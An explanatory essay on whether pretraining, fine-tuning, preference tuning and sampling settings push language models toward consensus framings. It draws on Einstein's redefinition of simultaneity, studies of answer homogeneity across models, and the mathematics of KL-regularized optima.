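# Why training pressures may push language models toward consensus framings

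## What the claim says and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions as an assistant. People who use these assistants to think about research or philosophy often complain that the answers stay within the consensus framing of a topic, meaning the established way a field poses a question and defines its terms. They say the assistants seldom offer a heterodox redefinition, meaning a proposal to change what an established term means. They usually attribute this to how the models are trained.

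The complaint combines three claims. The first is that if a model is asked the same question a hundred times, its answers resemble one another. The second is that each answer is close to what most people in the field would have written. The third is that a model can't work with a term whose meaning someone has changed, or propose such a change itself, and instead reverts to the old meaning or produces nothing usable.

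A model can have one of these faults without the others. It might give the same eccentric answer every time, which is low variety without typicality. It might write a hundred quite different research proposals that all assume the field's definitions, so it would score well on variety but the complaint about framing would still apply. An assistant that defaults to the textbook may also reason well from a new definition when given one. Similarity across answers is therefore only weak evidence about what a model can do with a changed concept.

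### Simultaneity before and after 1905

Physics has a clean example of a redefinition. In the mechanics that physicists used before 1905, two events either happened at the same time or they did not, whoever was asking. Einstein (1905), in *On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, asked what "at the same time" meant. An observer can compare an event with a clock that stands right beside it. But that gives no meaning to comparing an event at a place A with an event at a distant place B, so Einstein laid down a definition. Send a flash of light from A when the clock there reads $t_A$. Let it reflect at B when the clock there reads $t_B$, and return to A at $t'_A$. The two clocks are synchronous if

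$$t_B - t_A = t'_A - t_B,$$

that is, if the outward and the return trip take equal times. Distant events are simultaneous when clocks that pass this test show the same reading.

Einstein imagined a rod of length $r$ moving lengthwise at speed $v$, with a clock at each end that always agrees with the stationary clocks it passes. By those clocks, light going out takes $r/(c-v)$, where $c$ is the speed of light, because the far end is moving away from it. Light coming back takes only $r/(c+v)$, because the near end is moving toward it. For a 300-metre rod at half the speed of light, that is 2 microseconds out and two thirds of a microsecond back. Observers riding on the rod who apply the definition therefore find that its clocks are not synchronized, while stationary observers find that they are. Whether two distant events are simultaneous thus depends on the observer's motion. Einstein reached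 this conclusion by redefining "simultaneous", without a new particle or measurement.

Part of that content was already in print. In *The Measure of Time*, first published in French in 1898, Poincaré (1913) denied that anyone has a direct intuition of simultaneity. He argued that people rely on many small rules and keep them because they are convenient. For example, astronomers assume that light travels at the same speed in all directions. No experiment can verify this assumption directly, yet it supplies a rule for deciding which distant events happened together. Walter (2014) recounts that Poincaré soon afterwards interpreted "local time", a quantity from Hendrik Lorentz's equations for moving bodies, as the reading of moving clocks that observers had synchronised by light signals. Poincaré still distinguished local time from the "true" time of the ether, the medium that was supposed to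 carry light, whereas Einstein dropped true time. For clocks on earth a kilometre apart, Poincaré put the difference between local and true time at a third of a nanosecond.

If a language model trained on everything that physicists and philosophers had published by 1904 never mentioned that simultaneity might be a convention, it would be omitting a minority framing that its training text contained. Never proposing to abandon true time would be a different failure, because the model would have had to invent an idea that, as far as this record shows, nobody had written down. Explanations based on training mostly address the first kind of failure, and arguments about "new ideas" often confuse the two.

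### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with next-token pretraining. Developers split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and have the model assign a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger the penalty, called cross-entropy loss. Developers then make small adjustments to the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, to reduce the penalty. Repeating this over an enormous corpus yields what *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as a distribution that matches the data. The resulting model, called a base model, only continues text.

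Matching the training data is a weaker pressure toward consensus than it may sound. Suppose nine in ten texts on simultaneity treat it as absolute and one in ten treats it as a convention. After a neutral opening, a base model that has fitted this distribution perfectly will treat simultaneity as a convention about one time in ten, and nothing in the loss pushes that share lower. An opening that reads like a sceptical philosopher's essay would raise it. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) similarly describes models in general as extrapolating from the regularities of their training data in a direction set by the context.

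Base models do not reliably answer questions, so developers next apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training with the same kind of loss on example instructions paired with good answers. Preference tuning follows. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices and then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well. Without a limit, this adjustment would push the assistant toward whatever the reward model scores highest, so developers add a KL penalty, which grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the one that entered this stage. *Diverse Preference Optimization* explains that a weak penalty lets high-scoring answers take up more of the probability, which reduces variety,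 while a strong one keeps the assistant close to a model that serves human preferences less well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

Many developers then add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or code that must pass tests. RLVR is a main part of training reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Familiar wording earns no reward by itself, since the program checks only the result. But someone has to set the terms of a task before a program can check it, so this stage gives a model little practice in questioning terms. RLVR also needs variety, because the model learns by trying different solutions. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on making models' samples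 more diverse, points out that improvement stalls once the attempts are all variants of one solution.

After training, the sampling temperature also affects what users see. The model produces probabilities for each token, and the software draws from them at a chosen temperature. If the odds are nine to one for the consensus at the token where the two framings of simultaneity diverge, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 raises them to 81 to 1, and at 0 the consensus is always chosen. A temperature of 2 lowers them to 3 to 1 but produces more stray tokens everywhere else. A released assistant may therefore look uniform partly because of its temperature setting. That is probably not the only cause, since *PRISM* cites evidence that the training data used after pretraining, and the resulting weights, also reduce variety.

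### Three hypotheses and their predictions

The simplest hypothesis is that pretraining pushes models toward consensus framings. A model fitted to likely text produces likely text, and a consensus framing is almost by definition the likely one. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* makes a strong version of this case, arguing that minimising prediction error on data whose inputs and labels were defined in advance confines a system to the concepts in that data. For example, William Farr mapped cholera deaths in nineteenth-century London and found more of them on low ground. He blamed noxious air and organised his records around that theory. Djajadikerta argues that a system trained on those records could have predicted which districts the next outbreak would hit hardest without ever identifying a waterborne microorganism as the cause. The argument is convincing for a table with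 fixed columns, but less so for a large collection of texts that also includes dissenters such as Poincaré.

If pretraining causes the bias, base models should show it before any assistant training. The bias should also increase with how common a framing is, from mild where a field is split to strong where nearly all the literature uses one framing. Pretraining would explain why a single answer tends to be typical, but it doesn't explain well why a hundred answers would be nearly identical, because a base model that matches its corpus should give the minority view about as often as the corpus does.

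Preference tuning is another possible cause. *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour the more familiar of two equally good answers. It draws on older findings in psychology, for example that people come to like what they encounter often and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. Because such a bias would be in the ratings themselves, a perfect reward model would reproduce it, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that collecting more ratings would not remove it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the KL penalty, which is also part of preference tuning. It gives a proof that when groups of raters disagree, the trained model gives the majority's answer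 far more often than the majority's share of the population would justify.

If preference tuning is the cause, raters should favour familiar framings when quality is equal, and the model's bias toward those framings should grow during tuning. Growth in the bias without such a preference among raters would point to the optimisation. If raters do have the preference but the bias does not grow, their preference would be doing little harm.

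The remaining hypothesis is mode collapse, in which a model's answers narrow to a few likely ones compared with its base model's. On this hypothesis, the model can still produce the rarer framings, but ordinary questions elicit them less often, so a different prompt should bring them out. *Verbalized Sampling* illustrates this with jokes about coffee. Five separate requests for a joke return the same pun about a mugging, whereas one request for five jokes with their probabilities returns five different jokes. The paper's explanation is that each form of request has its own most likely response, and when the request is for a distribution of answers, that response is a varied set. Asking for several answers at once may matter more than asking for their probabilities, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for all the answers in one list did about as well.

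An equivalent test for concepts would be to ask a model for five definitions of simultaneity, including some that most physicists would reject. If the minority framing appears, training had made the model less likely to give it but had not erased it. The test is little help with a framing that nobody has written, because the model has no learned answer that another prompt could recover.

Mode collapse also differs from the other two explanations because either of them could produce it. Pretraining can leave a distribution so lopsided that a little later sharpening, or a low temperature, removes the remaining minority framings. Preference tuning can sharpen a distribution that was fairly even. Showing that a model has collapsed therefore doesn't establish the cause. Whether a model counts as collapsed also depends on what it is compared with. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion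 in LLMs* compares models with a target set of texts instead of a base model, and reports that some models vary too much.

### Whether the limit is structural

Some writers hold that current models cannot leave the prevailing framework at all. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that AI would compress a century of discovery into five to ten years. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied in his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model* that he expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He drew partly on his own experience as an excellent student who turned out to be a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. He wrote that Copernicus proposed that the earth orbits the sun "despite all his training dataset", while models mostly fill gaps between things people already know. He later told Fortune (2025)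 that great discoveries and great art depend on the most interesting output and rarely on the most likely one.

Wolf's examples are of different kinds. Special relativity changed what a term meant, but using CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, to edit genes was a new application of a known mechanism. His forecast holds only "if we just continue on current trends", and he puts much of the blame on tests with closed answers and the aim of building compliant helpers, both of which developers could change. He also outlines a better test, which would use a discovery too recent to be in the model's training data and check whether the model starts to produce the right questions.

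Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind takes a harder line. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) divides reasoning into induction (finding patterns in data), deduction (deriving consequences from premises) and abduction (inventing an explanation). He accepts that models can do the first two, and even thinks that a model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity. But he calls models "structurally incapable" of the jump to those assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* clarifies that models can pick the best of several known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but can't invent a cause for which no words exist yet.

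Zahavy gives two reasons. First, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly, so a system that learns by reducing error would have had nothing to drive it toward a new theory. Second, Einstein reached his theory by imagining the bodily experience of falling, which a system trained on text does not have. Neither reason involves preference tuning. Zahavy proposes training on simulated worlds in which a system can intervene, and he limits the proposal to the physical sciences.

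This argument rests on one historical case, with no experiment on a model. The point about missing error fits a program trained on planetary positions better than it fits a language model, whose loss measures errors in predicting text. Zahavy allows that an AI could notice the clash between the constant speed of light and absolute time, much as a programmer spots a bug, but he doubts that it could choose the repair. Poincaré had already published part of the repair for simultaneity.

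In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the programmer and blogger Sean Goedecke doubts that any structural limit prevents models from doing so. He argues that people also build ideas by recombining what they have absorbed, so if recombination could never yield anything new, people could not make discoveries either. He adds that base models write something close to a human stream of consciousness, from which a good idea might well emerge now and then. Writing when OpenAI's o3 was a current model, he conceded that no notable idea had yet come from a model, and suspected that nobody had built the right tools around one. He considered the view that discovery needs physical experiments, but mathematics needs none, and he saw no interesting results from models there either. By January 2026, Zahavy could cite a system called Aristotle that had produced verified solutions to open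 research questions. Such results weaken Goedecke's concession that models had produced no notable ideas, though a proof that settles an open question usually doesn't change what its terms mean.

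## How alike the answers of released models are

All three hypotheses assume that released models give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had GPT-4o search a public archive of real chatbot conversations for English queries with many reasonable answers, and it picked out 26,070. One is "Name one meaning of life", but more than half ask for creative writing, such as a joke about electric cars. They put 100 of these queries to more than 70 models, and each model answered each query 50 times. The temperature was 1, so a low setting cannot explain what they found.

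The paper compares answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have nothing in common. For the 25 models covered in detail, the average similarity among a model's 50 answers to one query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Randomly paired answers to different queries scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to advertise a phone case. Rewording the query barely reduced similarity, which was 0.82 among answers to one wording and 0.78 between answers to different wordings.

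Jiang and colleagues then raised the temperature to 2 and switched to min-p, a sampling rule designed to add variety without producing nonsense. Even so, 61.2% of answer pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity. Jiang and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but they list shared training data and later assistant training among the possible causes.

They also examined the systems that score answers during training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers, and compared these with the scores of six reward models and four language models acting as judges. The scores tracked the average human rating less well when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed. A reward model may give unequal scores to answers that people like equally, and training would then push the assistant toward one of them. Part of the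 drop would occur with any scorer, because noise accounts for more of the variation in ratings when real differences in quality are small. The result also doesn't show that reward models favour the most common answer, since the test measured agreement with people, not the familiarity of the answers.

### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Whether 0.8 is high depends on what it is compared with. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original comparison was far too easy. It compares the similarity of two answers to the same query with the similarity of answers to different queries, such as a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two people answering the same query would also produce texts more similar than those if they stayed on topic.

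A better comparison uses answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained the original responses of 43 models and found such pairs in two ways. For 50 queries, they used an algorithm to group the answers' embeddings and paired answers from different groups. For 15 queries, they had a language model label the main idea of each answer. Different-idea pairs found by the first method had a typical similarity of 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8. For the second method, the figures were 0.70 and 20%. A good part of the apparent convergence therefore comes from the texts answering the same question in the same format.

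Some convergence remains, because 61.2% is about two to three times as high as those figures. To estimate roughly how much, suppose that every pair sharing an idea scores above 0.8, and that 32% of pairs with different ideas do too. About 43% of all pairs must then share an idea to bring the total to 61.2%. If only 20% of different-idea pairs score above 0.8, the share is about 52%. If some same-idea pairs score below 0.8, the true share is higher. The estimate is loose because the percentages come from different sampling rules and sets of queries, but it suggests a lot of repetition for questions with so many possible answers.

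Neither team measured how varied people's answers to these queries are. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants and dropped it because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions. Without human answers, nobody can say whether the models' answers are more uniform than the writing the models learned from.

Similarity scores are also a poor measure of whether answers share an idea. When a pair of answers that share an idea is compared with a pair that don't, the first pair scores higher only about 73% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. This matters for framings because an essay that treats simultaneity as a fact and one that treats it as a convention would share most of their vocabulary, so their embeddings could be close even though the essays disagree about the concept.

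The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models and saw two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compares time to, and the second cluster mostly disappeared. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. In 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, 80.5% used the river. The relabelling refutes the two-cluster description, but it hardly makes the models look more varied. Time is an extreme topic, though. In samples of 100 answers, the most common idea appeared in 68% of answers about time but only 23% of those about nature. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, so a model could favour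 it just by reflecting its training text accurately.

Different prompts shifted the answers somewhat. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Across twelve topics, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable answers to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas rose by no more than chance could explain, and many more answers became hard to classify. The mode collapse hypothesis gets some support from this result, because changing the prompt brought out rarer answers, but the gain was modest.

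Even a rare metaphor for time doesn't change the underlying concept. A poet who calls time a thief and one who calls it a river may both believe that time is absolute.

### A census of one-word answers

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids embeddings by asking for answers so short that a program can check whether they are identical. He gave 96 prompts of the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only" to 105 models from more than twenty developers, eight times each. He then merged plurals and spelling variants and counted the answers.

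In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses. The models named the Sahara as a desert 99% of the time, oak as a tree 95% and carrot as a vegetable 92%. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of responses. Answers varied more in categories without an obvious best example. Honesty, the most common virtue, made up 23%. When the prompt was "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

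Oak still led with 95% when Parikh dropped the one-word limit, so the limit did not cause this concentration. Weak or unusual models did not cause it either, since the 87 models from major developers gave slightly more concentrated answers than the whole group.

He also scored how unusual each model's answers are. If the other models gave answer $a$ a total of $n_a$ times, the surprisal of that answer is

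$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{n_a + 1}{N + V},$$

where $N$ is the total number of answers from the other models and $V$ is the number of distinct answers, including those of the model under test. Adding 1 to the count keeps the score finite for an answer that no other model gave. Each additional bit means that the answer is half as likely among the other models.

The 105 models gave 816 valid answers to "Pick a word", with 122 distinct words. "Serendipity" came up 372 times and "lantern" 24 times. If a new model outside the group answers the prompt three times, with "serendipity", "lantern" and a word that no other model gave, $V$ is 123 and the denominator is 939. The first answer scores $-\log_2(373/939)$, or about 1.3 bits. The second scores $-\log_2(25/939)$, about 5.2 bits, and the third $-\log_2(1/939)$, about 9.9 bits. A model's overall surprisal is the average of such scores over all the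 prompts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, at 1.00 bits, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, at 5.30.

The census distinguishes between giving a typical answer and repeating the same answer. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs while the models as a group favoured cheddar, so its answer was unusual but never varied. WizardLM-2, which hobbyists like for its personality, scored 3.04 bits at a temperature of 1 but only 0.94 at a temperature of 0, the lowest of any model. Its answers varied, but the most likely ones were very conventional, and the unusual ones came from sampling.

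Models that don't give the most common answer often give the same alternative. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. In an earlier panel of 44 models, asking for an unusual fruit raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian. Asking for something rarer may therefore produce the standard example of a rare thing.

Unlike the metaphor studies, the census includes a human comparison, a published survey of American undergraduates from around 2004. For each category, Parikh used the first example each student wrote down. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 shared categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For instance, only 31% of students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of students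 but only 3 of 828 model answers. The students were more concentrated on countries because 66% named the United States, where they presumably lived.

The students wrote long lists, while each model answered eight times, so the two procedures differed. But a gap remained when each model had a single vote. On the 14 categories with full human data, the most common answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The students were also from one country and mostly the same age, so a broader group would probably have varied more. Overall, the evidence is fairly strong that models are more uniform than people on this simple task.

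It is much weaker evidence about concepts. "Name a tree" is a request for a familiar member of a category whose meaning is taken for granted, so oak is a good answer. A model that always says oak might still follow an argument that botanists should drop the category because trees do not form a single family of plants. The prompt also gives no reason to prefer one answer, whereas a question in physics or philosophy usually comes with arguments that could move a model away from its default answer. The risk of omission still carries over to concepts. If models drop orange, which one student in seven named first, they may also drop a minority definition that appears in a field's literature.

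### Why common words do not explain common answers

Parikh tested whether models simply repeat the most frequent words in written English by looking up the frequency of every answer they gave. The leading answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is about three times as common as "carrot" in general text, yet it made up only 4 of the 828 vegetable answers. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked.

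He also calculated that if a program drew from the same answers in proportion to their frequency, the models' favourite answers would take 12% on average, whereas they actually took 63%. Frequency therefore usually predicts the wrong favourite and greatly underestimates the favourite's share. The test somewhat favoured the frequency explanation, because it considered only words that some model had given and counted every use of a word, so uses of the verb "rose" counted towards the flower. More frequent words did tend to get more answers within a category, but the relationship was weak.

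This doesn't rule out pretraining as the cause, because a word's probability in context can be very different from its overall frequency. People write "potato" in recipes and on shopping lists, but "carrot" may well be much more common in quizzes and children's books that give an example of a vegetable. A model that fitted its training text perfectly would then answer "carrot" when asked for an example, even though "potato" is more common overall. Likewise, what matters for simultaneity is how texts explain the term, and the overall frequency of the word "absolute" is a poor guide to that.

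Parikh has some direct evidence that the preference begins in pretraining. He took the leading answers in each category, about six on average, and checked which of them four base models gave the highest probability. The base models ranked the overall winner first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. The ranking was largely in place before any assistant training. But a ranking doesn't show how large the lead is, and a base model could give oak the highest probability while still naming other trees most of the time.

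### Changes across releases and training stages

If assistant training were steadily making models more conventional, newer releases should have lower surprisal. Across 58 models from six major developers, surprisal fell somewhat with release order. But developers also release models of different sizes, and the trend nearly vanished when Parikh compared small models with small and large with large. Shuffling the release dates would produce a trend as strong as the remaining one about 42% of the time. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen models did become more conventional. Claude models did too until Anthropic's fifth generation, when several became less conventional again, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98 bits.

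Training after the base model can make a large difference. DeepSeek V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits, while V3.2, which descends from it through further training without a new pretraining run, scored 3.23. The gap shrank to about half a bit at a temperature of 0, so most of it came from a wider spread of answers. By contrast, 22 of the 25 models that let users switch off reasoning gave more conventional answers with it on. The average score was 1.54 bits with reasoning and 2.10 without.

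Parikh could follow training more closely in OLMo and Tülu, two model families whose developers publish a copy after each stage. He scored each copy against the answers of the 105 released models, so a lower number means more conventional answers:

| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
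| Tülu 3 8B | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

By far the largest drop came with SFT. In the larger OLMo model, the share of answers that matched the released models' most common answer rose from 23% to 54% after SFT, and only to 58% after DPO. In Tülu, the later stages slightly reduced this share. Preference tuning therefore seems to be a minor contributor for one-word answers, although other studies of training stages use longer texts and do not all agree.

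Part of the drop is an artefact, because base models have not yet learned to answer questions. Comparing the probabilities of the leading answers avoids this problem. In the larger OLMo model, the winner came first in 68% of categories both before and after SFT, but SFT raised its share of the probability from 44% to 58%. SFT therefore seems to have strengthened a preference the model already had from pretraining.

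The pattern was different for "serendipity". The larger OLMo base model never picked it in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the most common choice, at 14%, and the later stages reduced that to 7% and then 2%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of those examples include a made-up tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often, 21 times. Parikh treats this as a correlation and suggests retraining a model with and without those examples to test whether they are the cause.

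## What the training objectives imply in theory

Parikh's counts show what released models and their earlier copies output, but they can't isolate the cause. Because developers train models by optimising explicit formulas, one can also work out mathematically what a perfectly trained model would do.

### Cross-entropy and a 2% framing

Suppose that 98% of the relevant texts treat simultaneity as a fact and 2% treat it as a convention. Let $q$ be the probability that a model gives the minority framing at the point where the two kinds of text diverge. Its average cross-entropy loss there is

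$$L(q) = -0.02 \ln q - 0.98 \ln (1-q).$$

This has a single minimum, at $q = 0.02$, where the loss is about 0.098. A model that gave the minority framing a probability of 0.1% would have a loss of 0.139, and one that gave it zero probability would have an infinite loss. With any number of framings, the loss is lowest when the model matches the data, because cross-entropy equals a fixed amount, set by the variety in the data, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the data. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they match. In *Lecture 10* of his course on how developers turn base models into assistants, Lambert calls this form of the divergence "mass-covering" because the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for something in the data approaches zero.

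The probabilities a model is trained to match depend on the context. If a sceptical opening sentence is 20 times as common in the minority texts as in the others, a well-fitted model should raise the probability of the minority framing from 2% to about 29% when the context contains that sentence.

Pretraining alone should therefore lead a model to represent framings in proportion to their share of the data. Real models don't reach the minimum loss exactly, and the pressure to get small shares right is weak. Giving a framing 1% when its share of the data is 2% raises the loss by only 0.004. We should therefore expect errors in both directions rather than a steady drift toward the majority.

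SFT trains a model to match the distribution of its example answers. If the people or models who wrote those examples nearly always used the textbook framing, a perfectly trained model would too. This could explain some of the large drop in unusual answers that Parikh found after SFT, even if the loss itself has no flaw.

Sampling settings can then remove an alternative framing that training preserved. A temperature of 0.5 cuts the 2% framing to 0.04%, and top-p sampling can remove it altogether. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 95%. A consensus token at 98% passes that threshold by itself, so the model never produces the alternative.

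How much sampling settings reduce a minority framing's share depends on where the framings diverge. A model might reach the minority framing through three successive word choices, each with a probability of about 27%, for an overall probability of about 2%. Top-p sampling at 95% would keep the rarer word at each step, because the more likely word's 73% is below the threshold. A temperature of 0.5 would still cut the framing's share to about 0.2%.

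Cross-entropy loss puts almost no constraint on how much probability a model gives to a framing that nobody has written. The loss scores a model only on text in the corpus, so two models with the same loss can give very different probabilities to a sentence that isn't there. Language models give every possible token some probability, so any sentence, including gibberish, has some chance of being generated. Whether an unwritten framing gets enough probability to appear in practice depends on how the model generalises from its training text.

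### The optimum under a KL penalty

Preference tuning changes the objective. Write $r(y)$ for the reward of an answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for its probability under the reference model and $\pi(y)$ for its probability under the model in training. The usual objective is the average reward minus a KL penalty with strength $\beta$:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

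To find the best possible $\pi$, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + \beta \ln Z$. Put that into the objective and the reference terms cancel, leaving

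$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The optimum is therefore $\pi^*$, and $Z$ drops out when one compares two answers $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)} \times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

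The final odds between two answers are the reference model's odds times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward gap. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current $\beta$ in open-instruct, an open-source training library. At that value, if two answers start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, the multiplier is $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the split becomes 88 to 12. At $\beta = 1$, the same gap would give 52 to 48. A value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten.

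When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential is 1, so their odds stay the same as in the reference model, whatever $\beta$ is. This is normal in RLVR, where every correct solution scores 1. Suppose the reference model solves a problem by the usual method 49% of the time, by an unusual method 1% of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. With a weak penalty, the optimum is close to 98% and 2%. The unusual method's share doubles because wrong answers almost disappear, but the usual method is still 49 times as likely.

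The formula does not favour consensus as such. An answer that starts with a probability of 2% needs a reward advantage of $\beta \ln 49$ to become as likely as one that starts with 98%. That advantage is 3.9 at $\beta = 1$ but only about 0.2 at $\beta = 0.05$. With a weak penalty (small $\beta$), the optimum depends heavily on the reward and little on how common each answer was before. If raters slightly preferred heterodox framings, a weakly penalised model would produce them often.

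### Why common settings give a single peak

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the odds formula to examine whether the optimum itself is varied, meaning that every high-reward answer has a high probability. They find that common settings specify an optimum with one peak, so more computing power, better data or a better optimiser would not help.

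They describe two ways this happens. First, when the penalty is weak, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they call commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another to which the reference model gave the same probability. Second, if good answers earn equal rewards but the reference model strongly favours one of them, the optimum favours it just as strongly.

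Only the first of these is mode collapse in the sense of a model producing a narrower range of outputs than its base model. In the second, the consensus framing already dominated in the base model and training failed to correct this, so the reward did not cause the dominance.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to prove the opposite, though both results follow from the same formula. It shows that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues' definition of mode collapse is more useful in practice, because no user will ever see an answer with a probability of $10^{-43}$, even though that probability is not zero.

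Their theory doesn't fully explain their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the base model's odds, so it can't explain why some runs apparently settled on 2. Something in the training process besides the objective helped narrow the answers.

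GX-Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy that raises each good answer's reward just enough to offset its lower probability under the reference model. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The gain was smaller on open-ended chat prompts, where the better version averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 4.0 for the starting model. Variety measured by embeddings remained below the starting model's. The remedy would work for a heterodox framing only if the framing's original reward were already high enough for it to count as a good answer.

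Reversing the direction of the KL penalty does not avoid the problem either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the form of the optimum, but equally rewarded answers still keep their old odds relative to each other. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful about replacing KL with another measure of divergence. They argue that researchers have largely overlooked this as a way to keep RLVR from lowering a model's chance of success over many attempts while it improves the first attempt.

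### Adding a preference for familiar text

So far the reward could favour anything. The typicality hypothesis gives it a direction. *Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that the reference model finds probable:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the raters' bias (the paper also has a noise term, which is the same for all answers to a prompt and cancels). Dividing by $\beta$ and taking the exponential turns the bonus into $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$. The optimum already contains one factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so the exponents add:

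$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Any positive bias among raters toward familiar answers makes $\gamma$ greater than 1. Among answers of equal true quality, this has the same effect as sampling whole answers at a temperature of $1/\gamma$, so familiar answers become more likely even though they are no better than the others.

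Take three equally good framings that the reference model gives 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. One estimate of $\alpha$ in *Verbalized Sampling*, from ratings of equally correct answers, is 0.57. The optimum would then be:

| Setting | $\gamma$ | Common framing | Less common framing | Rare framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, any $\beta$ | 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| $\alpha = 0.57$, $\beta = 1$ | 1.57 | 72% | 24% | 4% |
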